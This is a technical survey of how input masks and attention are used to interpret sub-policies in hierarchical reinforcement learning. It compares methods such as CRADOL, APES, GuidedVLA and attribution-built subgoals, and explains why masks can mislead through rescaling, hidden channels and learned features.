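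Goyal and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk to a randomly chosen goal in a maze. They started with four copies of one pretrained walking policy and trained them further as primitives. The robot reached the goal in 68% of attempts with 3 possible goals and 40% with 10. The corresponding success rates were 18% and 7% for the option-critic, and 21% and 11% for an agent with an explicit upper level.

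The paper illustrates the idea with a drawing in which one primitive deals with boxes, another with gates and a third with spheres. The information cost can't confirm such a description because it is a single number per state, and a cost of 3 could come from the key's position or the wall colour.

Even as a measure of quantity, the cost is only an upper limit. Averaged over states, it has two parts:

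$$\mathbb{E}_s[L_k] = I(S; Z_k) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_k)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)$$

The first part, the mutual information between state and code, is the information the primitive takes in. The second measures how far its codes are from a standard normal distribution overall. An encoder that outputs a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1 in every state takes in no information, yet its KL divergence from the standard normal is 4.5. This primitive would score higher than one that takes in 3 units of information and has no second part. The penalties on the divergence discourage such codes, but the rule for sharing rewards encourages them.

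The evidence that the primitives specialize comes from records of which one was active. Goyal and colleagues trained four primitives to make a simulated figure imitate walks, runs, jumps and flips. They then plotted the states and goals in which each primitive was active, along with the actions it proposed, and found that the primitives formed distinct clusters. Like a log of active options, these plots help show where a sub-policy acts, but they don't isolate the features that influence its actions.

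### A fixed set of modules for each option

CRADOL comes closer to a mask that could show what an option uses. *Context-Specific Representation Abstraction for Deep Option Learning* (Abdulhai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduces it for mazes in which the agent sees only its surroundings and has to remember the rest. The agent's memory consists of several small recurrent networks, or modules. Each option has a row in a lookup table, with one number per module. While an option runs, the agent activates the $k$ modules with the highest numbers in that row and sets the others' input to zero. The active modules update their memories, exchange information and pass the result to the option's action policy and termination function.

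The numbers in the table also scale the input to the active modules, so training can adjust these numbers using gradients. After training, the table acts as a fixed mask over modules. Abdulhai and colleagues chose a fixed selection because an option that could switch modules from step to step would eventually have access to everything. The policy over options doesn't use the table and has a small memory of its own. In the Attention Option-Critic, by contrast, an option's mask also affects the value the agent uses to choose that option.

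The argument for the design is that it reduces the number of possible policies. A deterministic policy picks one of $|A|$ actions in each of $|B|$ situations the agent can distinguish, so there are $|A|^{|B|}$ such policies. Abdulhai and colleagues' example has 4 actions, 16 situations and 3 options. If every option uses all the actions and distinguishes all the situations, the total is $3 \times 4^{16}$, or about 13 billion. If each option had to distinguish only 6 situations, the total would be $3 \times 4^6 = 12{,}288$.

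In KeyDoor, where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, CRADOL's average reward at the end of training was 0.87 over ten runs, against 0.55 for the option-critic. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to what each option can ignore, and so expect a smaller benefit in simpler tasks. The final rewards don't fit this well, because CRADOL's lead was 0.36 in an empty room, 0.35 in a maze of several rooms and 0.32 in KeyDoor. Over the whole course of training, the lead was largest in KeyDoor, but smaller in the maze than in the empty room.

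Two other experiments support the explanation better. In one, the agent had to move to the correct one of several marked positions. CRADOL's lead grew as Abdulhai and colleagues added 3 and then 23 irrelevant positions. In the other, the agent controlled a robot arm and observed only four numbers, all of them relevant. CRADOL did about as well as the option-critic on this task.

The main result for explanation is the map from options to modules. In KeyDoor, each of the three options ran during a different part of the task and had a different set of modules. The different sets are weak evidence of specialization, because the agent had only four modules and activated three at a time. Each option therefore left out one module, and any two options shared two. If the omitted module were chosen at random for each option, all three sets would still differ 37.5% of the time (24 of 64 cases).

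Abdulhai and colleagues also measured how strongly the options correlate, but their text and figure caption disagree. In the text, they write that options 1 and 3 have the higher correlation because opening the door depends on having the key. The caption gives the higher correlation to options 1 and 2, but also lists that pair as having a low correlation. It labels option 1 as getting the key and option 2 as opening the door, so the text's explanation fits options 1 and 2 better than options 1 and 3. Without a correction, readers can't use this measurement to determine which options share information.

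An ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system, provides firmer evidence that separate sets of modules matter. The variant in which all options shared one row of the table, and hence the same modules, had the second-lowest performance. The only variant that did worse gave each option its own way of passing information between modules. Separate sets therefore help the agent learn, though the ablation doesn't show what the modules contain.

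The restriction is also looser than it appears from the table, because active modules can read the memories of inactive ones. Suppose "open the door" stored the door's position in a module that "fetch the key" doesn't activate. That module stops updating while "fetch the key" runs, but the active modules can still retrieve the stored position, which is still correct because the door hasn't moved. All modules also draw on the same observation, so no module is tied to a particular feature. The table shows which modules each option updates. To conclude that an option ignores the door, one would also have to find out where the agent stores the door's position and whether the option retrieves it.

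### Attention that all sub-policies share

*Crossmodal Attentive Skill Learner* (Omidshafiei, Kim et al., 2018) gives an option-critic agent both sight and sound. At each step, a small network uses the current input and the agent's memory to compute one weight for sight and one for sound, which sum to 1. The agent multiplies each sense's features by its weight and feeds the results into a memory that all options share. The weights form a state-dependent mask with only two different values, and every option receives the same mask.

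In one task, the agent had to mine gold with a pickaxe or iron with a shovel. The two ores looked identical and differed only in the sound they made when the agent was near. The agent with attention learned the task, but an agent without attention did not. In an example episode, the weight on sound rose until step 6 as the agent approached the ore, then dropped to 0 once the agent had heard the signal.

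Omidshafiei and colleagues then checked whether the sound affected the agent's memory. Two sets of gates control what the memory discards and what it takes in. They recomputed each gate without one input at a time and measured the change. If $f$ is the gate's normal value and $f_{-m}$ its value without input $m$, the share of input $m$ is

$$\rho_m = \frac{|f - f_{-m}|}{\sum_{j} |f - f_{-j}|}$$

Before step 6, sound had a positive attention weight, but its share of the influence on both sets of gates was essentially zero. At step 6, it became the main influence on both. Omidshafiei and colleagues interpret the earlier attention as anticipation of a useful signal. The attention weights in those earlier steps therefore didn't show which inputs influenced the gates. The test covers one episode and doesn't measure the effect on actions, so sound may have had some other influence.

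In another of their tasks, an option could act on information missing from its input. The colour of a key indicated which of two doors to open, and the key disappeared when the agent picked it up. Agents with neither memory nor options kept opening the same door. Omidshafiei and colleagues found that agents with options but no memory did better because these agents stored the colour in their choice of option. If an agent runs option 0 only after finding a blue key, option 0 can head straight for the blue door without receiving any information about the key. Even an accurate mask over option 0's input would not show that the choice of door depended on the key's colour.

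The paper also reports strong scores in two Atari games, but those agents had only one option, so the scores provide no evidence about differences between sub-policies.

*Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Salter, Hartikainen and colleagues, 2022) describes APES (Attentive Priors for Expressive and Transferable Skills), which learns a mask for the upper level of an agent. A high-level policy picks one of ten skills, and a low-level policy turns the skill into an action. Without being told the task, a third network, the prior, predicts which skill the high-level policy will pick. On a new task, a penalty for departing from these predictions steers the agent towards sequences of skills that made sense on earlier tasks.

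Salter and colleagues multiply the prior's input by a soft mask $m$. The agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(r_t - \alpha_0 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\Big)\right] - \alpha_m H(m)$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi_0$ is the prior, and $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_m$ set the strength of the two penalties. $H(m)$ is the entropy of the mask after scaling its weights to sum to 1. Four equal weights have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.17, so the last term favours masks that concentrate on a few inputs. The general formula allows one mask for each module of the hierarchy. In the experiments, only the high-level prior has a learned mask, and no skill has one of its own.

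Salter and colleagues use the mask to manage a trade-off between expressive and transferable skills, which they support with two theorems. First, adding inputs to a network can never reduce the difference between the inputs it receives in old and new tasks. Suppose a door was equally often in two places during training, and in a new task it is in the first place 90% of the time, while the key's position varies as before. The inputs don't change for a network that receives only the key's position, but if it also receives the door's position, they diverge by about 0.51, and the network may have learned habits that no longer work. Too many inputs therefore hurt transfer. Second, a prior with more inputs can, on average, imitate the policy more closely, so too few inputs leave it unable to capture useful behaviour.

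The experiments show both effects. In one environment, the agent had to walk through corridors in a given order, and in the other, a robot arm had to stack blocks by weight. The table gives the average return on new tasks for priors with different inputs.

| Input to the prior | 2 corridors (expert: 1) | 4 corridors (expert: 8) | 4 blocks (expert: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20 steps, learned mask | 0.92 | 7.03 | 3.36 |
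| Last 20 steps, no mask | 0.15 | 3.79 | 1.10 |
| Last step and current observation, no mask | 0.80 | 6.33 | 3.13 |
| Current observation only, no mask | 0.00 | 2.96 | 2.05 |

The learned masks put most of their weight on recent actions. In the corridors, the last action usually suffices, because an agent halfway down a corridor should keep going. The mask also let through some of the latest observation, which the prior needs at the ends of corridors. For stacking, the weights covered a short history of actions and were smaller for older ones.

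The stacking mask gave almost no weight to the gripper's position, though it matters when stacking blocks. Salter and colleagues explain that the prior can infer the position from the other observations and from recent gripper actions. If they are right, the low weight means that the feature is redundant, and the prior's predictions may still depend on where the gripper is. They had also removed the blocks' locations from the prior's input by hand, so the lack of attention to those is a design choice. The mask helps show which inputs the prior relies on to predict the next skill, but all ten skills share it, so it can't show how the inputs they use differ.

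*GuidedVLA* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds attention heads with assigned roles to a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Attention heads are parallel units that each gather information from the input, and they normally develop their roles without guidance. GuidedVLA assigns each added head a kind of information rather than a skill, and picking and placing share the same heads.

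One group of attention heads learns to attend to the relevant object. Its training loss is the negative logarithm of the share of attention that falls on image regions labelled as that object. A second group learns to recognize the current stage, such as picking or placing, from stage labels. A third group can attend only to depth features, which describe distances in the scene. The system learns by imitating demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, and has neither termination functions nor a policy over options.

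On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test with changes to cameras, lighting and object layout, the added heads raised the success rate from 68.2% to 75.4%. The share of attention on object regions rose from 8.1% in the original model to 84.0%, but this mainly shows that training achieved its goal, since the loss directly rewards attention on those regions. The network adds the guided heads' output to that of the original attention branch, so the robot's movements can still depend on background details that the guided heads ignore. The stage heads can help a person identify which stage the robot is in, and the object heads show where they attend, but neither shows all the information that a skill uses.

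### What an option aims at

Attribution can also help to build an option. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) describes a six-step procedure in which the agent uses attribution to pick out the few features that define an option's subgoal. Many earlier methods made an option reproduce an entire earlier state, including details irrelevant to the task. Bagaria and colleagues compare this to learning to ride a bicycle and then trying to recreate the colour of one's T-shirt as well as one's balance.

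1. The agent explores while a network estimates how novel each state is. The estimate is roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a state that the agent has encountered $N$ times.
2. If the highest novelty on a path is more than one standard deviation above the running average, the agent saves that state, $s_N$, together with one or more familiar states from the same path.
3. An image-processing method divides the picture of $s_N$ into candidate features, such as a key or a character.
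4. The agent works out which features account for the jump in novelty. In simple environments, it replaces one feature at a time with its value in a familiar state and keeps the feature if novelty drops by more than a threshold. In more complex ones, it uses DeepSHAP, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a network's output.
5. The agent builds a classifier that compares only the selected features with their values in $s_N$.
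6. The classifier becomes the new option's termination function and the source of its training reward. The agent then learns an action policy that makes the classifier fire.

In the key-and-door grid, the agent might hold the key for the first time, with a novelty of 1, after many visits to states with a novelty of 0.1. Changing "holds the key" back to 0 might lower the novelty to 0.1, while changing the agent's position might lower it only to 0.95. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent would keep "holds the key" and discard its position. The new option's subgoal would be to hold the key, wherever the agent is.

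Bagaria and colleagues tested the method in two grid worlds and in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and rare rewards. It had the best final performance in all three, ahead of two agents without options and an agent whose subgoals required the whole screen to match. In the Atari game, one classifier checked only whether the player was in a certain part of the screen, and it gave a positive result in many rooms. Another checked whether the player had a sword near two skulls.

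Bagaria and colleagues tested whether the agent with whole-screen subgoals did worse only because it discovered worse subgoals. They gave it and the agent that selected features the same set of novel states in Montezuma's Revenge and let each build its own classifiers. The agent that selected features finished with a return of about 1,100, and the other stayed at 0. Bagaria and colleagues think the whole-screen subgoals covered too few states for the agent to learn to reach them.

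The selected features explain an option's aim unusually directly. They determine when the classifier fires, and apart from a time limit, the classifier alone determines when the option stops, so the subgoal doesn't have to be inferred from behaviour. But the subgoals aren't always sensible. One classifier fired only if the player picked up a key with exactly one life left, and others depended on moving enemies that the agent can't control.

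The selected features don't show everything the action policy uses. Bagaria and colleagues crop only the picture of the goal, and the policy also receives the full current screen. To reach the subgoal "holds the key", the agent has to know its own position and the key's position, and neither is part of the subgoal. The attribution also explains the novelty estimate at the moment the agent created the option, before any policy for that option existed, so the classifier would stay the same even if the policy later learned to steer by wall colour.

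### The methods side by side

The table lists the seven designs other than the Attention Option-Critic, with what each one restricts and what a person can learn from the restriction.

| Method | What it restricts | How it learns the restriction | Main finding | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest functions, Khetarpal and colleagues | The states where an option is likely to start | By gradient, from option values | Options specialized by region in four rooms | Where does the option start? |
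| Information-constrained primitives, Goyal and colleagues | The amount of information a sub-policy takes in | Information costs, with reward shared by bid | 68% success in a maze with 3 goals, against 18% for the option-critic | Where does the sub-policy act, and at most how much information does it use on average? |
| CRADOL, Abdulhai and colleagues | The memory modules an option updates | A lookup table trained with the agent | 0.87 in KeyDoor, against 0.55 for the option-critic | Which modules does the option update? |
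| Crossmodal Attentive Skill Learner, Omidshafiei and colleagues | The balance of sight and sound, for all options together | A network that computes weights at each step | Positive weight on sound while it barely affected the memory gates | Which sense does the agent weight more at this moment? |
| APES, Salter and colleagues | The input to the prior over skills | A soft mask with an entropy penalty | 0.92 on the two-corridor task, against 0.15 without the mask | What does the prior use to predict the next skill? |
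| GuidedVLA, Jia and colleagues | The roles of added attention heads, which all skills share | Object and stage labels, and a fixed link to depth features | 75.4% success on LIBERO-Plus, against 68.2% | Which object do the guided heads attend to, and which stage do they detect? |
| Attribution-built subgoals, Bagaria and colleagues | The features that define an option's subgoal | Attribution of a jump in novelty | Return of about 1,100 with the same novel states, against 0 for whole-screen subgoals | What does the option aim at, and when does it stop? |

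## What a mask proves about a sub-policy, and what it cannot

A fixed mask can prove that an option ignores a feature. The option receives $x_i = m_i s_i$, where $s_i$ is the observed value of feature $i$ and $m_i$ is its mask entry. If $m_i$ is exactly 0, then $x_i$ is 0 whatever $s_i$ is. Two observations that differ only in feature $i$ therefore give the option identical inputs, so its outputs are identical too.

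In the key-and-door grid, suppose the mask of "open the door" has a 0 for wall colour. If someone repaints the wall and the feature goes from 0.4 to 0.9, the option still receives 0, so its action probabilities, termination probability and estimated value stay the same. This holds for a network of any size. Chunduru and Precup don't state this result. Like the other calculations for the grid here, it follows from the definition of a mask and was not measured on a trained agent.

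A mask can rule a feature out, but it can't show that the option uses one, because the weights applied after the mask can discard a feature whose mask entry is positive. Suppose the option's preference for moving right is $2x_4 - 2x_1 + 0x_2$, where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_4$ are the masked positions of the agent, the key and the door. Even if the mask entry for the key's position is 0.8, that position has no effect on this preference because its weight is 0.

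The mask entry also has to be exactly 0. If it is 0.01, a later weight of 100 restores the feature to full strength. A sigmoid, a common function for keeping numbers between 0 and 1, never reaches 0. *MaDi* (2023), which trains masks for agents without options, illustrates the problem with a camera image masked before training. The mask is close to 0.5 everywhere and turns the image grey, but the outline of the target is still faintly visible.

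One can round a soft mask's small entries down to 0 after training and check that the agent still performs well, or train hard masks from the start. Hard masks are awkward to train because a choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) compares classifiers that learn which input features to select. Its own classifier, which uses soft masks, took 5 seconds on a synthetic task, while two that make hard selections, REAL-X and INVASE, took 76 seconds and 79 minutes, although these were also much larger networks.

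Removing information can also hurt the agent. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024), game-playing agents that received only masked views did slightly worse than a variant without this restriction. The paper suggests that the masks may filter out relevant information early in training, before the agents can do the task.

### Three ways around a zero

Even an exact zero rules out only the direct effect of a feature's current value on one option. Another feature can carry the same information. Suppose that in every training episode, the wall is dark whenever the door is on the right. An option with a 0 on door position and a 1 on wall colour can then take the agent straight to the door. Moving the door alone would not change the option's actions, as the zero guarantees, but the zero doesn't show that the option can't find the door.

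A penalty on large masks doesn't help choose between the two features. If they always have the same value and the same weights, mask entries of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) produce the same signal and have the same sum, so which of these masks a person sees depends on chance. Varying the features independently during training fixes this, but it requires control over the environment.

An option can also get information from the past. The mask for "open the door" might have a 0 on the key's position, but the option starts when the agent picks up the key, so the agent's own position at that moment is the key's position. If the agent has a shared memory, "fetch the key" can also store the key's position there for "open the door" to read, much as CRADOL's active modules can read inactive ones. A designer can prevent this sharing by giving each option a private memory that receives only that option's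 masked observations. The option then loses everything the agent learned under other options, which may be most of what it needs in a maze.

Finally, an option's mask limits the inputs the option can use once it runs, but the policy over options can base its choice on anything that another option receives. Suppose "fetch the key" is worth 7 when the key is near and 4 when it is far, while "open the door" is worth 5 either way. Moving the key away makes the agent choose "open the door", even if that option's mask is 0 on the key's position.

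The Attention Option-Critic gives a stronger guarantee for the whole agent. Every decision comes from a masked observation, so if every option's mask is 0 on a feature, that feature's current value can't affect the choice of option, the actions or the terminations. In the grid, this guarantee would cover only the wall colour.

### One-hot observations

The four-room masks apply to a one-hot code, and here the algebra leaves little for a mask to explain. Let the first layer of the network have weights $W$, with one column $W_c$ for each cell $c$, and a constant term $b$. When the agent is in cell $c$, only that entry of the observation is 1, so the first layer computes

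$$W(m \odot s) + b = m_c W_c + b$$

The mask only scales the signal for the current cell. In a corridor of four cells with the mask (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), the option's linear layer outputs $0.8W_1 + b$, $0.6W_2 + b$, $b$ and $b$, so the option cannot distinguish the last two cells. If the task requires moving left in one and right in the other, the mask shows that this option cannot do both reliably.

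The map proves nothing comparable about what the option's actions depend on, because the observation contains only one fact, the agent's cell. The map also doesn't prove where the option runs. In the masked cells, the option's value depends on $b$ alone, and if that value is 6 while the other options are worth 5, the agent will run it there. This may partly explain why Chunduru and Precup's options sometimes ran where their masks were near 0.

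A mask can show which facts an option may base its actions on only if the designer gives it one value per fact. For example, if the agent's position is a one-hot code of 25 cells and the key's position is another, each group of 25 entries can share one mask value. The mask then shows whether the option may use the key's position, but it no longer maps the grid cell by cell, and the designer has to know beforehand which facts to separate.

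### Rescaling

A mask entry and the weight that follows it affect the network only through their product. If the entry for door position is 0.8 and the weight is 1, a door position of 0.9 produces a signal of 0.72. An entry of 0.4 and a weight of 2 produce the same signal. Someone comparing the masks would think the door mattered half as much to the second sub-policy, although the two behave identically. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025), which deliberately splits the weights of ordinary networks into factors, calls this a rescaling symmetry.

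How much one can still compare depends on whether the options share their first layer. Take these numbers for a shared layer:

| Feature | Shared weight | Mask of "fetch the key" | Signal strength | Mask of "open the door" | Signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door position | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Wall colour | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The masks can safely be used to compare one feature across the two options. "Open the door" receives the door's position three times as strongly as "fetch the key" does, and any change to the shared weight would affect both equally. Comparing two features within an option is unreliable because their shared weights can differ. In "open the door", the wall colour signal is less than a sixth as strong as the door signal, even though its mask value is three times as large. Differences in units also distort this comparison, since a position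 in pixels is a larger number than a position between 0 and 1.

If each option has its own first layer, mask entries can't be compared even across options. "Fetch the key" could have a weight of 10 on the door's position, giving a signal of 1.0, which is stronger than the signal in "open the door" despite the lower mask entry. Chunduru and Precup's four-room network has a shared first layer, so one can compare options cell by cell. But this compares only the signal entering the network, which later layers can amplify or suppress differently for each option.

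A sparsity penalty on the mask alone does not fix the scale of its entries, because training can shrink an entry from 0.8 to 0.008, raise the weight a hundredfold and avoid nearly all of the penalty. Adding a penalty on the weights changes this. If training penalizes $m^2 + w^2$, where $m$ is the mask entry and $w$ is the weight, then the smallest penalty for a product of 0.36 is 0.72, at $m = w = 0.6$. The unequal pair 0.3 and 1.2 gives a penalty of 1.53. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025) proves more generally that in networks with gates, which are multipliers like mask entries, training cannot settle at an unbalanced pair, because a small step towards balance keeps the product the same and lowers the penalty.

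With such a penalty, an entry becomes the square root of the product, so two features in one option can be compared by their effect in the first layer. But a mask entry can't exceed 1. Products of 4 and 9 would need entries of 2 and 3, so both entries stop at 1 and the features look equally important. If the designer penalizes $m$ and $w^2$ instead, each entry also depends on the penalty weights. Halving the weight on the mask then raises an entry by about 26% for the same product, so masks from runs with different penalty weights aren't comparable.

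A penalty on weights can close gates by itself. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) found that some image networks came out far sparser than intended because the penalty depended on both the weights and the gates, so closing gates was an easy way to reduce it. The paper solved the problem by blocking the penalty's gradient from reaching the gates. Without that step, a low mask entry may partly reflect the penalty rather than the task.

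Diversity penalties make this problem worse, because training can reduce the similarity between masks without changing what the agent does. The ideal masks for the two options, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), have a cosine similarity of 0.67. Both options need the agent's own position and "holds the key". If training halves those two entries in both masks and doubles the shared weights on those inputs, the agent behaves exactly as before, but the similarity falls to 0.33. With entries of 0.1 and weights ten times as large as the originals, it falls to 0.02. The masks would then make it look as if the two options hardly use the agent's position, although neither could work without it.

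It is safer to report the size of the product, multiplied by how much the feature typically varies, than to report the mask. This adds no computation during training, but it still describes only the first layer, and a picture of the products doesn't show the mask itself. Hard masks avoid the ambiguity altogether, but they don't show how much each feature matters.

### The mask as a hidden channel

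State-dependent masks have a more serious problem, because the network that computes the mask receives the whole observation. The zero guarantee relied on $m_i$ staying constant. When it varies, feature $j$ can affect the option through the mask entry of another feature $i$:

$$\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial s_j} = s_i\,\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial s_j}$$

Let feature 1 always equal 1, and let its mask entry equal feature 2. Then $x_1 = s_2 \times 1 = s_2$. The option receives the value of feature 2 in the place of feature 1, even if the mask entry for feature 2 is 0.

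The feature "holds the key" stays at 1 while the "open the door" option is running properly. Suppose the mask network sets the mask entry for "holds the key" to the door's position, and the entry for the door's position to 0. If the door is at 0.9, the option receives 0.9 as its "holds the key" input and can use that value to steer. A person who inspected the mask would conclude that the option depends heavily on whether the agent has the key and not at all on the door's position.

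Hard masks leave this channel open. Two entries that are each 0 or 1 make four patterns, one for each direction in which the agent can move. As long as both features are nonzero, the mask network could select the move and the option could map the pattern to that move.

Researchers have found this in classifiers that consist of two networks: a selector, which picks the features to show, and a predictor, which gives an answer from those features. A state-dependent mask relates to an option as the selector relates to the predictor, although these classifiers are not agents. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a method called L2X to recognize handwritten digits from a single selected pixel, and it was right 96.0% of the time. The value of one pixel doesn't contain enough information to identify a digit that reliably. The selector had identified the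 digit from the full image and encoded it in its choice of pixel.

To confirm this, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on images with randomly chosen pixels, so that it could not learn the selector's code. EVAL-X's accuracy was 11.4% on L2X's selections, barely above chance for ten digits. For INVASE, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. They also proved that if the features determine the answer and there are at least as many features as there are possible answers, the best solution under this kind of training selects at most one feature. With 784 pixels and ten digits, the objective therefore rewards encoding the digit in the choice of pixels.

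They also proved a result that closely fits the key-and-door grid. Some features matter only because they determine which other features matter, and joint training favors selectors that leave these out. Whether the agent holds the key is one such feature. A selector could show the key's position when the agent lacks the key and the door's position when the agent has it. The predictor could then infer from the selection itself whether the agent holds the key, so the selector would never need to show that feature. In synthetic tasks with a switch feature of this kind, which was always relevant, INVASE selected it in 38% to 47% of cases and L2X in 24% to 62%.

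Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define this formally in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes if knowing which features it selected helps to predict the answer beyond what their values reveal. Their example uses three coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ is 1, the answer matches $a$ with probability 0.9, and otherwise it matches $b$ with the same probability. An explanation that shows $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0 never shows $c$. Given only that $a$ is 1, the answer is 1 with probability 0.7. Given also that the explanation selected $a$, the probability rises to 0.9, because the selection reveals that $c$ is 1.

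Puli and colleagues prove that this explanation gets the best possible score on two common tests, ROAR and FRESH, which both check whether the features left out can still predict the answer. EVAL-X is better because its highest-scoring explanation never encodes when there is no limit on size. But if an explanation may show only one feature, EVAL-X also scores the encoding explanation above one that always shows $c$. Puli and colleagues therefore developed STRIPE-X, a score that provably ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

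*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) shows that a selector avoids the problem if and only if the probability of a selection depends only on the values of the selected features. The paper's smallest example has two independent features, each 0 or 1, and the answer is their sum. The selector shows the first feature if both are 1, the second if exactly one of them is 1, and nothing if both are 0. It hides 62.5% of the feature values, but each masked observation matches exactly one pair of values, so a predictor can recover both features and the answer.

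Language models have the same problem. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) trained a selector to pick sentences for a text classifier and found that in most cases the selector learned to signal the class to the classifier, usually through the position of the sentence it picked. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the selector picked only a full stop from a positive beer review. The paper also reports that a predictor trained on a random tenth of each review reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while a predictor trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments. Some of that gap is probably memorization, since the first predictor did much worse on new reviews.

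Liu and colleagues note that researchers value such selectors for their "certification of exclusion", the guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. This guarantee holds only for the predictor considered alone. The selector reads the whole text, so the unselected parts can still affect the prediction by influencing what it selects.

Some evidence from reinforcement learning has the same gap. *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that agents without options took almost the same actions from masked images as from full ones, and concluded that the masks highlight the evidence behind those actions. The matching actions show that the masked image contains enough information to act on, but without a further test, they don't show that this information came from the bright regions rather than from the shape of the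 mask. Chunduru and Precup's Atari masks could have the same problem. Their penalty on open entries favors packing information into fewer of them, but nobody has tested whether the network does this.

The simplest remedy is a fixed mask, which automatically satisfies Oosterhuis and colleagues' condition. Puli and colleagues make the same point about an explanation that always selects the same features. But a fixed mask is less flexible. For example, a fixed mask over pixels can't follow a moving character.

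A hierarchical agent with fixed masks still has a smaller channel for information about the state. The mask changes whenever the agent changes options, so over a whole episode the mask depends on the state, though it can take only as many values as there are options. In the grid, switching masks can convey to the action policies that the agent now holds the key, even if both masks have a 0 on that feature. Two options can convey only one bit per choice, but one bit was enough for Omidshafiei and colleagues' agents to remember a key's colour.

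REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own remedy, keeps the flexibility but trains the predictor on random selections, so it cannot learn a code. It lost much less under EVAL-X, dropping from 93.8% to 86.7% on the digits, and always selected the switch in the synthetic tasks. However, the predictor has to handle any subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, reaching 32 with five features.

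Whether REAL-X solves the problem is disputed. Ellinson and colleagues list it among the methods that avoid leakage, and it passed their test by selecting the switch every time. Oosterhuis and colleagues calculated the best accuracy possible without leakage in a small task with ten features, and REAL-X, L2X and INVASE all exceeded it. Both findings can be true because selecting the switch rules out only one kind of encoding, while Oosterhuis and colleagues' test covers every kind. REAL-X's predictor cannot decode an answer hidden in the pattern of selected features, but its selector still receives the whole input and can choose features whose values happen to point to the right answer.

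Their alternative, SUWR, reveals features one at a time and bases each choice only on what it has already revealed. In the grid, it could first reveal whether the agent holds the key and then, depending on the answer, the position of the key or the door. It provably can't leak, but it has to make the first choice without seeing any of the observation, and each further choice needs another pass through a network. An agent would have to repeat these passes at every step.

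Ellinson and colleagues instead fill the hidden part of each feature with a random draw $\hat{s}_i$ from that feature's distribution:

$$z_i = m_i s_i + (1 - m_i)\hat{s}_i$$

The random draws stop the mask from passing information through a constant feature. If feature 1 is always 1, the draws are also 1, and $z_1 = m_1 + (1 - m_1) = 1$ whatever the mask is. But with options, the draws would have to come from states where the same option is running. "Holds the key" is 1 throughout "open the door" but often 0 at other times, and a draw of 0 would give $z_1 = m_1$, which would reveal the door's position again.

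In tests, this classifier typically selected the switch feature every time, compared with about 51% of the time for INVASE and 58% for L2X. It still selected it more than 99% of the time when the features were strongly correlated. The proof that leakage is impossible covers only hard masks with draws that respect those correlations, but the tested classifier uses soft masks and independent draws. On real credit-card data with synthetic labels, about a third of the features it selected in the switch tasks were irrelevant, roughly the same share as for competing methods. An agent that used the method would also have to act on partly random observations.

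### Masks over learned features

A separate problem is that a mask over learned features may not show which state variables an option ignores, even when the mask is fixed and its zeros are exact. Suppose the network turns the key's position $k$ and the door's position $d$ into two features, $h_1 = k + d$ and $h_2 = k - d$. An option with the mask (1, 0) ignores $h_2$, as guaranteed, but still depends on both positions through $h_1$. It is unaffected only by changes that keep $k + d$ the same, such as moving the key by 0.1 and the door by −0.1.

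Now suppose an option uses only the key. It needs both features to compute $h_1 + h_2 = 2k$, so its mask is (1, 1), which looks like attention to everything. Its mask is therefore less selective than the other option's, even though the option itself is more selective.

In Chunduru and Precup's main Atari network, each of the 512 masked features can combine all 3,136 outputs of the preceding convolutional layers, which cover the entire screen, so a mask over these features has no location in the image. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025), a study of game-playing agents without options, found that attention over ordinary convolutional features also produced blurred masks, and that preserving the image's layout through the network made them sharp. Sharpness makes a mask easier to read and is evidence that it is plausible, but not that it is faithful.

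Masking pixels avoids mixed features but requires the extra tuning that Chunduru and Precup reported. Their pixel masks also depend on the state, so they may create a hidden channel. Another approach is to build features that each describe one object, then apply the mask to those features. Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026) do this in *TransMASK* for robots that learn from human demonstrations, though they don't use options. Their features can come from a pretrained vision-language model that labels and outlines the objects in a scene. They call this separation fundamental to their approach, but it is demanding because any object the labelling misses has no mask entry of its own.

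### Differences that the penalty creates

A diversity penalty alone can make two options' masks differ, so different masks do not prove that the options need different information. The easiest way to make them differ is to let in a feature that neither option uses. The ideal masks in the grid, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), have a similarity of 0.67. Changing the second to (1, 0, 1, 1, 1) lets in the wall colour and lowers the similarity to 0.58. If the network gives wall colour a weight of 0, the agent performs just as well, but a reader could wrongly infer from the mask that "open the door" depends on wall colour. A sparsity penalty discourages this only if it outweighs the gain from making the masks differ.

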